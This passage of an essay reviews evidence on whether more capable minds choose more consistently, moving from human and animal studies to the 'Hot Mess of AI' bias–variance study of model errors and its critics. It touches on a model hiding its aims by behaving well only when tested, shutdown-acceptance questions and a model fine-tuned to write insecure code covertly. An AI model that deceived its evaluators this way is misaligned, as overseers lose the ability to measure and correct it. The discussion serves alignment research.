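One explanation for this pattern is that creativity and mental illness share some of the same traits. Forthmann and colleagues describe a model by Carson in which one of these traits is a weak mental filter, which lets more irrelevant information into awareness. A person with high intelligence and good working memory can pick out the useful parts and do something original with them. Someone without these strengths may be overwhelmed and become ill. If Carson is right, intelligence helps keep people with these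 traits stable, contrary to the idea that intelligence itself makes minds unstable.

### The mad-genius paradox

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has argued that creative people as a whole could have less mental illness than everyone else while the greatest of them have more. He calls this the mad-genius paradox. On this view, the mad genius need not be a myth even if most creative people are healthier than average.

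It is possible because great creators are so rare. Take an imaginary country of 100,000 people:

| Group | People | Number with a mental disorder | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in other work | 90,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Most creative workers | 9,900 | 594 | 6% |
| Eminent creators | 100 | 20 | 20% |

Creative people as a group have a rate of 6.1 per cent (614 in 10,000), well below the 10 per cent for everyone else. Yet an eminent creator is twice as likely to have a disorder as a person in other work, and more than three times as likely as a typical creative worker. Someone studying the country's registers would probably miss this, because the overall rate would fall only to 6 per cent if eminent creators were no more prone to illness than their colleagues.

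The Danish and Swedish register data don't rule out a link between genius and mental illness, but they show that an illustrator or a lecturer is unlikely to be a mentally ill genius.

It is much harder to show that the greatest creators are more often mentally ill. *Navigating the multiple dimensions of the creativity-mental disorder link* (Angeler, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports Simonton's finding that signs of mental illness increased with creative achievement among eminent writers and artists. Among eminent scientists, composers and thinkers, the relation was nonlinear. But few of these people ever saw a modern psychiatrist, and most evidence about eminent people comes from biographies, where biographers have more to say about a breakdown than about decades of steady work.

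Even a real difference could come from selection. An orchestra might keep a brilliant violinist who misses rehearsals because of illness, but dismiss a merely good one who misses as many. Among the violinists who stay, the ill ones will then be better players on average, although illness hasn't improved anyone's playing. The list of famous organisations in the hot mess survey has the same weakness.

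Illness might also help some people directly. Robert Schumann is said to have written an average of 12.3 pieces during his manic episodes and 2.7 during his depressive ones. But this compares two phases of the same illness, so it doesn't show how much he would have written if he had been healthy.

### What a diagnosis measures

Psychiatrists diagnose disorders mainly by distress and by how badly someone's life is going, neither of which is the same as having inconsistent preferences. Someone terrified of flying might take trains from Madrid to Stockholm every Christmas, at great expense, and hate every hour of it. Their preferences are still consistent, because they rank any train above any plane. A traveller in good mental health, on the other hand, might have cyclic preferences among three flights that differ in price, departure time and legroom.

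Some disorders are more relevant to the debate about AI. People with hyperkinetic disorder, the Norwegian category that covers what is now usually called ADHD, struggle to keep their attention on what they are trying to do. Addiction often leads people to act against aims they sincerely hold. In Norway, rates of both fell more steeply with ability than the rate of mental illness in general, with odds ratios of 0.73 per band for hyperkinetic disorder and 0.71 for drug abuse. This is some indirect evidence that more able people are better at sticking to their goals, but poor concentration will also lower a person's score on a timed test.

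Bipolar disorder can disrupt goals in a different way. A person might sign the lease on a restaurant during a manic episode in April and be too depressed to open it in August. If bipolar disorder were much more common among very clever people, that would suggest that high intelligence makes goals less stable over time. The Swedish and Norwegian studies suggest it is at most slightly more common among them, and most clever people never have it.

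None of this evidence covers people far more capable than ordinary people. The middle of the lowest Norwegian band corresponds to an IQ of about 70 and the middle of the highest to about 130, and even the UK Biobank's high group includes roughly one in fifty British adults. IQ is also a ranking, so a score of 130 shows that someone did better than about 98 per cent of people their age, but not how much harder the problems they can solve are. All these people also have the same basic kind of brain. A trend among them could easily stop or reverse in a mind that works differently or can do far more.

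The reasons clever people tend to be healthier may not apply to AI either. Clever people get more education and better jobs, and on average they suffered less abuse as children. An AI has no childhood, and its stability doesn't depend on having a good job.

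## Whether more able people and animals choose more consistently

More able people tend to have fewer mental disorders, but a diagnosis doesn't show whether someone's choices fit a single ranking of the options. Economists can test this more directly by watching what people choose as prices change.

Suppose a shopper buys only coffee and tea. On Monday coffee costs €2 a packet and tea €1. She pays €9 for four packets of coffee and one of tea, although one of coffee and four of tea would have cost €6. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she pays €9 for one packet of coffee and four of tea, although Monday's basket would have cost €6. Each day she could have bought the other day's basket and had €3 left to spend on more, so she seems to prefer Monday's basket on Monday and Tuesday's on Tuesday. If she likes having more of both drinks and her tastes haven't changed, no ranking of baskets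 fits both choices.

The economist Sydney Afriat proposed an index of how serious such contradictions are. It measures how far all the shopper's budgets would have to shrink before the contradictions disappear. If she had only €6 to spend each day, the basket she turned down would use up her whole budget, and her choices would no longer conflict. Her index is therefore 6/9, or 0.67. A shopper who never contradicts herself scores 1.

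A high score is evidence of only a basic kind of preference coherence, because the test requires a single ranking but not expected utility. Someone who makes the usual choices in Allais's example could still get a perfect score. The test can also be too strict. A shopper with a preferential gap between two baskets might take either, and the index would count this as a contradiction even though her preferences contain no cycle.

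### Who passes the test

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave a test of this kind to 1,182 adults from a panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices online. In each choice, they divided points between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that both had an equal chance. The exchange rate between the accounts varied, so giving up a point in one might add half a point to the other, or two points. At the end, the computer picked one of the 25 choices at random and paid €0.25 for each point in the winning account.

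The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove a person's contradictions. People with less education scored 2.6 percentage points lower than people with more, and older people scored 5.1 points lower than younger ones. In an earlier laboratory version, students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though their 50 choices gave them more chances to contradict themselves.

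The Cognitive Reflection Test, which 467 of the Dutch participants also took, measures ability more directly than education does. It has three questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The correlation between test scores and the consistency index was 0.193. If two participants were picked at random, the one with the better score would be the more consistent about 56 per cent of the time. Three questions measure ability crudely, so the true link may be stronger.

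Consistency was also associated with wealth. Households had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth when the person who handled their finances scored one standard deviation higher on consistency, even after Choi and colleagues allowed for income, education and occupation. The main estimate comes from only 517 households, which reported their own wealth. The influence could run in either direction, because managing money might teach people to choose consistently.

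People can get a perfect consistency score while choosing badly. Someone who puts every point into the first account, whatever the prices, never contradicts themselves, but often buys the more expensive account when both are equally likely to pay. Choi and colleagues checked for this by adding the mirror image of each person's choices, with the two accounts swapped, and the average index fell to 0.733.

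Consistency in one experiment also only weakly predicts consistency in another. Of the people in the Dutch study, 624 had also taken part in a different experiment on risky choices, where researchers estimated how often each person chose at random. The correlation between the two measures of consistency was only 0.178. It was low partly because the second measure assumed a particular form of utility function, but a general trait of consistency should have produced a stronger correlation.

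### Trainee truck drivers

The best comparison of consistency with IQ comes from 1,066 trainees at a large American trucking company. Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, offered them a series of choices between the same lottery and a rising sure payment. Someone who takes $5 over the lottery should also take $6, so anyone who took a payment and then chose the lottery over a larger one had contradicted themselves. A similar series offered a smaller payment soon or a larger one later.

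Trainees in the top quarter for IQ were about 25 per cent more likely than those in the bottom quarter to choose consistently in the lottery series, and about 15 per cent more likely in the waiting series. The pattern remained after Burks and colleagues controlled for age, schooling, income and personality. Choi and colleagues put the correlation between IQ and consistency in the Burks study at about 0.22, close to the figure in their own study.

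Burks and colleagues suggest that people perceive the value of an option with some error, and that as options get more complex, this error grows faster for people with less cognitive skill. This would explain why IQ mattered more for lotteries than for payments on a set date, which are easier to evaluate. If they are right, the contradictions are mistakes in judging value, not the stable cycle of preferences that a money pump needs.

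The trainees also provide some evidence about pursuing a goal over time. The company lent most of them the cost of their training and cancelled the debt after a year's work, yet more than half left before the year was up. Those with higher IQs stayed longer. Scores on a puzzle that tests planning also predicted who would stay, and they accounted for part of the link with IQ. But staying isn't always a sign of persistence, since the company dismissed about a quarter of those who left. More able trainees may also have judged better, before they signed up, whether they could stand weeks away from home.

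### Biases that ability leaves alone

Psychologists have found many kinds of inconsistency that hardly vary with ability. Keith Stanovich and Richard West, who did the best-known work on this, found no correlation between ability and a long list of biases in the seven studies of *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008). These biases included framing effects, where people respond differently to the same facts in different words, and the sunk-cost effect, where they stick with something because they have already paid for it. They also included the preference for certainty that leads people to violate Independence in Allais's example. So although more able people are somewhat more likely to have a single ranking, these studies gave no sign that they come closer to maximising expected utility.

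One of the experiments tested for "myside bias", the tendency to judge evidence by whether it suits one's own side. Stanovich and West told some American students that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in another car in a crash. About 78 per cent said the United States should ban it. Other students read that the Ford Explorer, an American car, was just as dangerous, and only 51 per cent said Germany should ban it. The gap was no smaller among the more able students.

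Each student in this experiment saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. Framing, anchoring and several other classic effects are largely independent of intelligence when different people see the different versions, according to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*. An able person who saw both versions might notice that the answers ought to match, but outside a laboratory people rarely get to compare their answers to two wordings of the same question.

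The participants were mostly university students, whose narrow range of ability could hide a link. Framing effects may also be more closely related to ability than the 2008 results suggest. Zhu and Feldman recruited 860 Americans to repeat older experiments on framing and similar effects, and again found links with numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers.

Stanovich and West also found biases that more able people avoid better. One is probability matching. If a light is red on 70 per cent of occasions and green on the rest, many people guess red 70 per cent of the time. They are then right on

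0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent

of occasions, whereas guessing red every time would make them right on 70 per cent. Another is belief bias, as when someone rejects a valid argument because its conclusion is false. ("All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly" is valid.) In the logic tasks, the instructions tell people to ignore what they believe. Stanovich and West argue that ability helps most when people know they have an intuition to override and doing so takes mental effort.

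### Being able and being disposed

Stanovich therefore distinguishes the ability to reason well from the disposition to do it. Someone may be able to check an argument for flaws but do so only when they dislike the conclusion. The ability and the disposition go together to some extent. *Cognitive Style and Political Animosity* (2024) defines cognitive reflection as the tendency to override a wrong intuition and think further, and cites meta-analyses that put its correlation with cognitive ability at about 0.5.

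Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, review 25 years of work on a questionnaire about such dispositions, in which people say whether they agree, for example, that one should always consider evidence against one's beliefs. Their answers predict performance on many tests of bias, often even after researchers allow for cognitive ability. Surprisingly, the answers don't predict who avoids myside bias, even though that is almost exactly what the questionnaire is about.

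The wording may be part of the problem. Stanovich and Toplak point out that a reader can take "belief" to mean anything from which supermarket has the better deli counter to how to vote in a presidential election. People who sincerely say that they revise their beliefs may be thinking of minor ones.

### Do numerate people polarise more?

In the "motivated numeracy" experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, people with better number skills were more partisan, which is more worrying than a bias unaffected by ability. Participants read a table of results from an invented study of either a skin cream or gun control and had to say what it showed.

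The task is harder than it looks. In an example from *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without it and fell in 21. Someone who compares only 223 with 107 will conclude that gun control increases crime. But crime rose in 75 per cent of the cities with gun control and 84 per cent of the others, so the table supports gun control.

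Numerate people did better than others when the table was about skin cream, or when the right answer suited their politics. Their advantage disappeared when the right answer didn't suit their politics. Kahan and colleagues inferred that numerate people used their skill to defend their own side.

The result has mostly failed to replicate. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) counts one independent success, in Australia, against six failures and three mixed results. In one of the failures, *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (2019), Connor, Sullivan and colleagues asked 746 Western Europeans about immigration and found no extra polarisation among the most numerate. Defenders of the original argued that the failures might come from small and unrepresentative samples. A 2017 guest post for Kahan's research group,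 the Cultural Cognition Project, also questioned whether one early failure was a convincing replication.

Stagnaro and colleagues tried to meet these objections. They used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, about twice the size of the original sample, and confirmed with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. Across five political topics, people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. But numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the original topic, the more numerate half of the sample showed less bias than the other half, though the difference could be due to chance.

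This fits the car experiment. Able people favour their own side about as much as everyone else does. Later work suggests there may be exceptions. In one study in *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, more numerate people were better at telling two fictitious studies apart, but it was unclear whether they favoured their own side less. *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated* (Cefala, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) found that more able people were better at judging news, including news that contradicted their own position, but that on some topics ability made the bias worse. Cefala and colleagues suspect that complex topics allow more motivated reasoning.

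Myside bias is also an odd kind of incoherence. Someone who excuses every fault in their own party and none in the other applies two standards of evidence, but does so very reliably, so their errors are mostly statistical bias rather than variance.

### Chimpanzees and starlings

In 2013 Stanovich argued that people sometimes break the axioms of choice because their minds are complex, while simpler animals find the axioms easier to follow. One reason is that people pay attention to context. A guest may take a dumpling when two are left but leave it when it's the last one. If we consider only the dumpling, the guest prefers one to none in the first case and none to one in the second. A pigeon would eat the dumpling in both cases, so its choices would be consistent.

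People also care about what their choices express, and they have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish they didn't. They might buy a packet on Monday, throw it away on Tuesday and buy another on Wednesday.

The animal evidence for this view includes a version of the ultimatum game that Zilhão describes in *Cognition and Rationality*. One player proposes how to divide a reward, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Human players often refuse a low offer because it's unfair. Chimpanzees nearly always proposed selfish divisions and accepted almost anything above zero, as the theory predicts for players who care only about their own reward.

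But the game is a better test of what the players want than of whether their choices are consistent. A person who refuses every offer below 30 per cent and accepts every offer above it is choosing consistently, by a ranking in which fairness counts. The chimpanzees' ranking is simpler, but nothing in the game shows that it's more coherent.

Zilhão himself objects to Stanovich's expectation that evolution makes animals consistent. Natural selection favours whatever spreads an animal's genes, and that needn't produce choices that fit a single ranking of the options in an experiment. Researchers have observed inconsistent choices in animals, and Zilhão concludes that birds, rats and chimpanzees are no more consistent than people.

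Some of the inconsistency may come from how experimenters describe the options. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) found that adding a poor third option could change which of two others starlings chose. The effect appeared only when the birds' energy reserves differed between tests. A hungry bird may reasonably choose differently from a well-fed one, so its choices can fit a single ranking if the description of the options includes the bird's hunger.

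The guest's choices also become consistent if "taking the last dumpling" counts as a separate outcome. Zilhão warns that adding enough details like this can make every animal consistent, so that calling an animal consistent means very little. Shah's twitching robot raises the same problem. A fair comparison between species would have to fix the list of relevant details in advance, and it's hard to see how one list could suit both starlings and people.

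### Slips and shared biases

Among people, ability seems to reduce slips more reliably than widely shared biases. More able people are somewhat better at keeping to one ranking of their options, and perhaps at finishing what they start. They have little or no advantage in judging both sides' evidence by the same standard, and results are mixed on whether they choose more consistently when the same question is worded differently.

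If this is right, the errors that able people still make should be less random than other people's, because random slips disappear before systematic errors as ability rises. Sohl-Dickstein expects the opposite in AI. The human evidence is only indirect, because neither Choi nor Burks gave people the same choice many times, which is necessary to separate bias from variance.

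## Whether the errors of larger AI models are more random

Researchers can ask a language model the same question 30 times and have it start afresh each time, whereas a person would remember the earlier answers. This lets them divide the model's errors into bias and variance directly. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues did this with AI systems to test the theory Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023.

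The study used four kinds of task. GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions. MMLU is also multiple choice and covers 57 subjects, and 100 questions were used from each. SWE-bench gives a model a bug to fix in a real software project, then runs unit tests, which are small programs that each check one thing the code should do. The last set consists of questions about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept being switched off, and the answer safety researchers hope for counts as correct.

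The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The Qwen3 models tested ranged in size up to 32 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, Hägele and colleagues put ten different sets of worked examples in front of each question and ran three attempts with each set, so variance on these two tests includes any effect of the examples.

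The two formulas they use are

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error.

An error-incoherence of 0 means that a model fails in the same way every time, and 1 means that its failures are all random.

### A calculation with unit tests

The coding tasks show most simply how the ratio behaves. Suppose a model passes a certain unit test in a fraction *p* of its runs. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so its average error is 1 − *p*. Its average result is *p*, which falls short of a perfect 1 by 1 − *p*, so bias² is (1 − *p*)². The variance of a result that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 is *p*(1 − *p*). The two parts add up as they should:

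(1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*.

Dividing the variance by the error gives *p*, so the error-incoherence on a single test is the pass rate. With many tests, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. If every test counts equally, the result is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a pass on a rerun.

Suppose a small model passes each of two tests half the time, and a larger model passes each of them 90 per cent of the time. The larger model's errors are "more random", because its error-incoherence is 0.9 and the small model's is 0.5. Yet its total error is lower (0.1 instead of 0.5), and so is its variance (0.09 instead of 0.25).

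This calculation uses the paper's formula but is not one of its results. It shows that a model's error-incoherence can rise just because the model becomes more reliable at things it could already do some of the time. This effect alone could explain any finding that error-incoherence rises as models improve, but a finding that it falls as they improve, or rises where they do worse, needs another explanation.

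### Longer reasoning

The finding that Hägele and colleagues call their most robust is of the second kind. On every task and with every frontier model, errors were more random when the model had reasoned longer or taken more actions. Models also did worse on the questions that took them longer, which by itself would have reduced the ratio.

One commenter thought the result was trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks, so naturally more of their error comes from mistakes. But mistakes needn't be random, since a model that has learned a false fact will repeat it at every attempt. Harder questions could have exposed more of these repeated errors instead.

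Harder questions might still lead to both longer reasoning and more random errors. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one. They found the same on SWE-bench when they split attempts by number of actions.

A critic on the online forum LessWrong accepted that longer reasoning correlates with more varied answers, but doubted that the models were the cause. The critic argued that on many questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long one can make a case for almost any of them. Longer reasoning would then lead to more varied answers no matter who was doing it, and the correlation would be due to the questions.

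Hägele and colleagues say they didn't test what causes the effect, so the objection holds as a point about causes. It matters less for predicting how AI will fail, because if long tasks leave room for more kinds of wrong answer, AI systems that work on them will fail in more varied ways. The objection also fits multiple-choice questions better than coding, where a unit test passes or fails no matter how many repairs look plausible.

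Attempts were more erratic when a model reasoned for longer on its own, but setting a larger reasoning budget slightly *reduced* error-incoherence on GPQA for every model except Sonnet 4. Larger budgets also improved accuracy. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget helps a model correct itself. As a rough check, they counted how often Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" in their reasoning. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU higher counts went with more random errors.

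Another critic accepted the finding but thought that it lumped together three kinds of failure:

- The model reads something important early on and has lost track of it by the time it acts.
- The model never looks for information that it could easily have found.
- The model has everything it needs, weighs it badly and makes the wrong choice.

The critic expected the first kind, losing track of information, to account for most of the randomness in long tasks, and proposed testing this by rerunning failed attempts with the important information repeated just before the point where the model went wrong. If the model then acted correctly, it had only lost track. Hägele and colleagues had themselves written that describing complicated incoherent behaviour in more natural settings remains an important problem. Their ratio measures how much outcomes vary, so it may not distinguish a forgotten instruction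 from a random choice.

### Larger models

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their errors were less random than those of smaller models on questions that needed little reasoning, but somewhat more random on the hardest group. Bias fell with size at about the same rate in every group, while variance fell more slowly on the hard questions.

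Results were similar on GPQA and for Google's Gemma 3 models. Meta's Llama 3 models were the exception, as their error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest MMLU questions. In the Qwen3 results, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

The pass-rate effect could explain the rise on the hardest questions but not the fall on the easy ones, since accuracy improved there too. The errors that large models still make on easy questions must be concentrated on questions they nearly always get wrong. Some of these could be faults in the test, because a good model will be marked wrong at every attempt if the answer key is wrong. Hägele and colleagues assumed for simplicity that the keys were right.

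Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, worked out what the ratio does on multiple-choice questions. When each answer is a single letter, error-incoherence comes to roughly

(1 − *m*) / (1 − *g*),

where *m* is the share of attempts that give the model's most common answer and *g* is the share that give the right one. If the most common answer is right, *m* and *g* are equal and the ratio is 1, however rarely the model slips. They made up some sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the code that Hägele and colleagues had released:

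| Right answers | First wrong option | Second wrong option | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the highest possible score, above one that guesses.

The same thing happens over a whole test. A weak model gets many questions wrong every time, and these pull its ratio down. As larger models learn to answer them, the ratio climbs towards 1. Graham and colleagues conclude that this alone could produce the reported trend with size. (Sonnet 4 and the OpenAI models mostly gave a probability for each option instead of a letter, so the formula doesn't apply to their main results, though Hägele and colleagues report the same pattern in both formats.)

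Graham and colleagues then went back to the original data with four simpler measures:

- how widely the answers to a question are spread (their entropy);
- how often two attempts at the same question disagree;
- how often an attempt departs from the model's most common answer;
- how often a model fails a question that it usually gets right.

In the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest on the hardest fifth of MMLU. The same was true on GPQA.

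These results don't contradict the original ones. Hägele and colleagues say that bias and variance both fall as models grow, and that they are interested in the mix of the two. In the example with two unit tests, two runs of the small model give different results on a test 50 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the large model, while error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The large model therefore seems more consistent by the first measure but less coherent by the second.

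The first published abstract stressed that "in several settings" larger models were more incoherent. The pseudonymous critic RobertM calls this selective in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, because error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew in most of the experiments. With Gemma 3 on MMLU, it fell in four of the five question groups and rose slightly in the hardest. RobertM softened this criticism after a commenter, David Johnston, pointed out that comparisons among the frontier models gave mixed results.

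Sohl-Dickstein replied that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments. Two of the three sources of evidence about size showed a clear rise in error-incoherence with intelligence, and the third was mixed. However, one of those two is the 2023 survey, whose raters never judged whether errors repeat, and the other is an experiment with toy models. Only the mixed evidence comes from measuring language models, so RobertM's argument is stronger on this point. The revised blog post calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

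### A toy optimiser

Hägele and colleagues used toy models to test whether a system learns what to aim at before it learns to pursue that aim steadily. A simple program walked downhill, in steps of fixed length, on a valley-shaped function of four variables with a single lowest point. They recorded 20,000 of these walks and trained small networks, built like language models, to predict the next step from the current position, digit by digit. The networks had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters.

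Each network then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Bias here is how far the average end point lies from the bottom of the valley, and variance is how widely the end points scatter. The networks always output the most likely digit, so the scatter comes from the different starting points, not from repeated runs from the same point.

Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias shrank much faster, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. Small networks tended to lose the path and stall, which kept their variance down. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to sustain a long series of actions.

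RobertM objected that a small network stalls halfway down because it isn't able to finish, not because it has a wrong goal, so its bias is weak evidence about systems that could do the right thing but tend to do something else. Sohl-Dickstein found this distinction confusing and answered that trends measured in toy systems have often held for much larger ones. He trusts such trends more than thought experiments about superintelligence. Johnston also took the experiment as evidence that models learn the right target first, but left open how strong that evidence was.

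The trends that have extrapolated so well mostly concern a model's total error, and it's less clear that the split between bias and variance will extrapolate in the same way. The networks also saw only walks towards the correct point, so they had no other target to learn. Hägele and colleagues note that bias can arise because a model departs from its training objective, or because that objective differs from what its developers wanted. They think the second source was negligible in all their tasks. They worry that where developers specify an objective badly, this source of bias will come to dominate as the rest of the error disappears.

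### The word "incoherence"

RobertM also objected to the measure's name, which was just "incoherence" in the original version. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 almost never errs, but it counts as extremely incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. A reader who saw the word in a headline would probably expect the opposite.

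Sohl-Dickstein accepted RobertM's point about the broken model, but thought the almost faultless one would be in a better position than a model with the same amount of bias, because any goal it pursued against its training would change from one run to the next. Johnston gave a fuller version of this defence, arguing that a highly capable model with the wrong objective would consistently choose the action that best served that objective. Random failures are therefore some evidence that a model doesn't combine high capability with the wrong objective, though Johnston didn't claim to know how strong that evidence is.

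Another commenter pointed out that acting randomly is sometimes the best strategy. The ideal player of rock-paper-scissors is completely unpredictable, and a measure based on one fixed move would count this as noise. The problem doesn't arise in the tasks Hägele and colleagues chose, which have definite right answers, but it would in negotiation or war.

One of the researchers conceded that the word "incoherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. This measure doesn't capture how few errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single attempt are consistent with each other. The team settled on "error-incoherence" and revised both the paper and the blog post. The original abstract states that models become more incoherent the longer they reason, whereas the revised one limits this claim to their failures. The blog post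 now states that the measure concerns the kind of error, not how often errors occur. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the first version of the post, which the team had written much more hastily than the paper.

He still defends the main conclusion. He argues that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors less random, and that longer tasks make them more random. Since smarter models will get longer tasks, he expects their failures to be more random overall. The data offer good support for the claim about longer tasks. But if each new generation also fails less often on tasks of any given length, the number of random failures could fall even while their share of all failures rises.

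RobertM's remaining complaint is that the tests can't detect a model that hides its aims. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, which is bias. That's true once the model acts on its aims, but if it behaves well whenever it's being tested, the bias won't appear in the measurements.

### Later models

Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025, and much more capable models have replaced the ones they tested. Researchers have since measured repeated failures in several ways, mostly without splitting the error into bias and variance.

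In their main experiment, Graham and colleagues asked 16 Anthropic and OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, the same 175 questions 20 times each. They tried to choose questions where ambiguity or indifference couldn't explain a contradiction. In one, someone who has had four beers wants to hear that it's fine to drive home. Another AI model then sorted each model's 20 answers to a question into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at the same time.

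A model that held two such positions equally often would score 2. The 16 models averaged 1.06, and each took the same position all 20 times on between 71 and 94 per cent of the questions. Graham and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the models are coherent. Their questions resemble the ones that companies train models to answer well, and the method was designed to catch only glaring contradictions.

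The same test gave very different results for versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers had trained further on narrow material. One version, trained to write insecure code without saying so, scored about 2.4 and gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times who it was. It had also become worse at school mathematics, but other versions that had not become worse at it still contradicted themselves more than the frontier models did. A model can evidently become less self-consistent without becoming less capable, at least in mathematics. For two versions trained on politically slanted economics, mixing ordinary examples into the training data restored normal consistency.

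How often a failure recurs also depends on what went wrong. *CausalDS* (2026) tests AI agents on data-science problems and runs each problem three times. When an agent made a data-analysis mistake on at least one run, it did so on all three 51.9 per cent of the time. The figure was 35.6 per cent for reasoning mistakes and 8.3 per cent for trouble with software tools. If every problem within a category had the same chance of going wrong on each run, those chances would have to be about 80, 70 and 40 per cent to produce these results. Such an agent's overall error-incoherence would therefore depend heavily on how many failures of each kind the test contained.

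*MortarBench* (2026), a test of agents that process mortgage applications, suggests that their errors are systematic. Each question appears twice, with different documents each time. When a Gemini model got the first version wrong, it was 10.7 times as likely to get the second wrong. The figure was 6.8 times for GPT-5.5 and 3 times for a Mistral model. The paper concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs.

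The ratios don't establish this, because they would also be high if some questions were simply harder than others. Suppose a model always gets 80 of 100 questions right and gets each of the other 20 wrong half the time, purely at random. It will get 10 wrong on the first version, and 5 of those wrong again on the second. Of the 90 it got right at first, it will get 5 wrong on the second. An error on the first version then makes an error on the second nine times as likely, since

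(5/10) / (5/90) = 9,

although every failure had an even chance of disappearing on a second try.

Errors on easy tasks can be systematic even when they look random. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) gives models 136 sets of four similar problems that should be within their reach. Among the 12 best models, failing one problem in a set hardly predicted failing the other three, but different models tended to fail the same problem. In one set of spatial puzzles, 15 of 18 models failed the same version. That version produced 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three together produced 11. Something in its wording or details must have misled nearly all the models.

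### Averaging several answers

Averaging *E* independent attempts reduces error because it divides the variance by *E* and leaves the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues tested this with o4-mini by collecting 320 answers to each GPQA question and averaging up to 32 at a time.

Suppose a model has a bias² of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3. Its total error is 0.4 and its error-incoherence is 0.75. Averaging ten attempts cuts the variance to 0.03 and the total error to 0.13, and error-incoherence falls to

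0.03 / 0.13 = 0.23.

So the system makes far fewer errors, and most of the remaining ones are systematic. Hägele and colleagues expect other kinds of error correction to work similarly. If they are right, a product could make mostly systematic errors even though the model inside it makes mostly random ones.

Taking a vote is the simplest way to combine answers, and whether it helps depends on how the wrong ones are distributed. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, express this as a margin,

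*p* − *κ*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the chance of a right answer and *κ* is the share of wrong answers that fall on the most popular wrong option. A positive margin means that more votes make the right answer more likely to win, and a negative one means that they entrench the error. The two models that each answered correctly 40 times in 100 illustrate both cases. The one that spread its mistakes evenly over three wrong options has a margin of 0.4 − 0.6/3 = 0.2, and the one that always made the same mistake has a margin of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

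Shen and Yao looked at questions where a vote among 20 attempts produced a wrong answer. The wrong votes often all went to a single option, and larger models and those built for reasoning concentrated their wrong votes more. This is nearly the opposite of what the hot mess theory predicts, but it applies only to questions where the majority was wrong. A larger model could repeat the same wrong answer more often on those questions while a growing share of its errors came from occasional slips on questions it usually gets right.

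Agreement between attempts is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the question is hard. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that agents were right 82 to 87 per cent of the time on tasks where they took much the same steps at each attempt, and 41 to 65 per cent where their steps varied widely. On the hardest questions, however, 52 of the 61 consistent cases were marked wrong, and the paper classes about 70 per cent of these as real commitments to a wrong answer. This high failure rate is partly due to how the questions were selected, since a question counted as hard only if most attempts at it had failed.

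Asking a model to check itself doesn't solve the problem either. Shen and Yao had Qwen3-8B answer questions immediately and then again after reasoning. On one set of puzzles about stories, it kept 62 per cent of its wrong first answers. When its answer partway through the reasoning differed from its final one, they asked it to choose between the two without telling it which was which. It chose the final answer more than 95 per cent of the time, and almost never chose the earlier one even when only that one was right.

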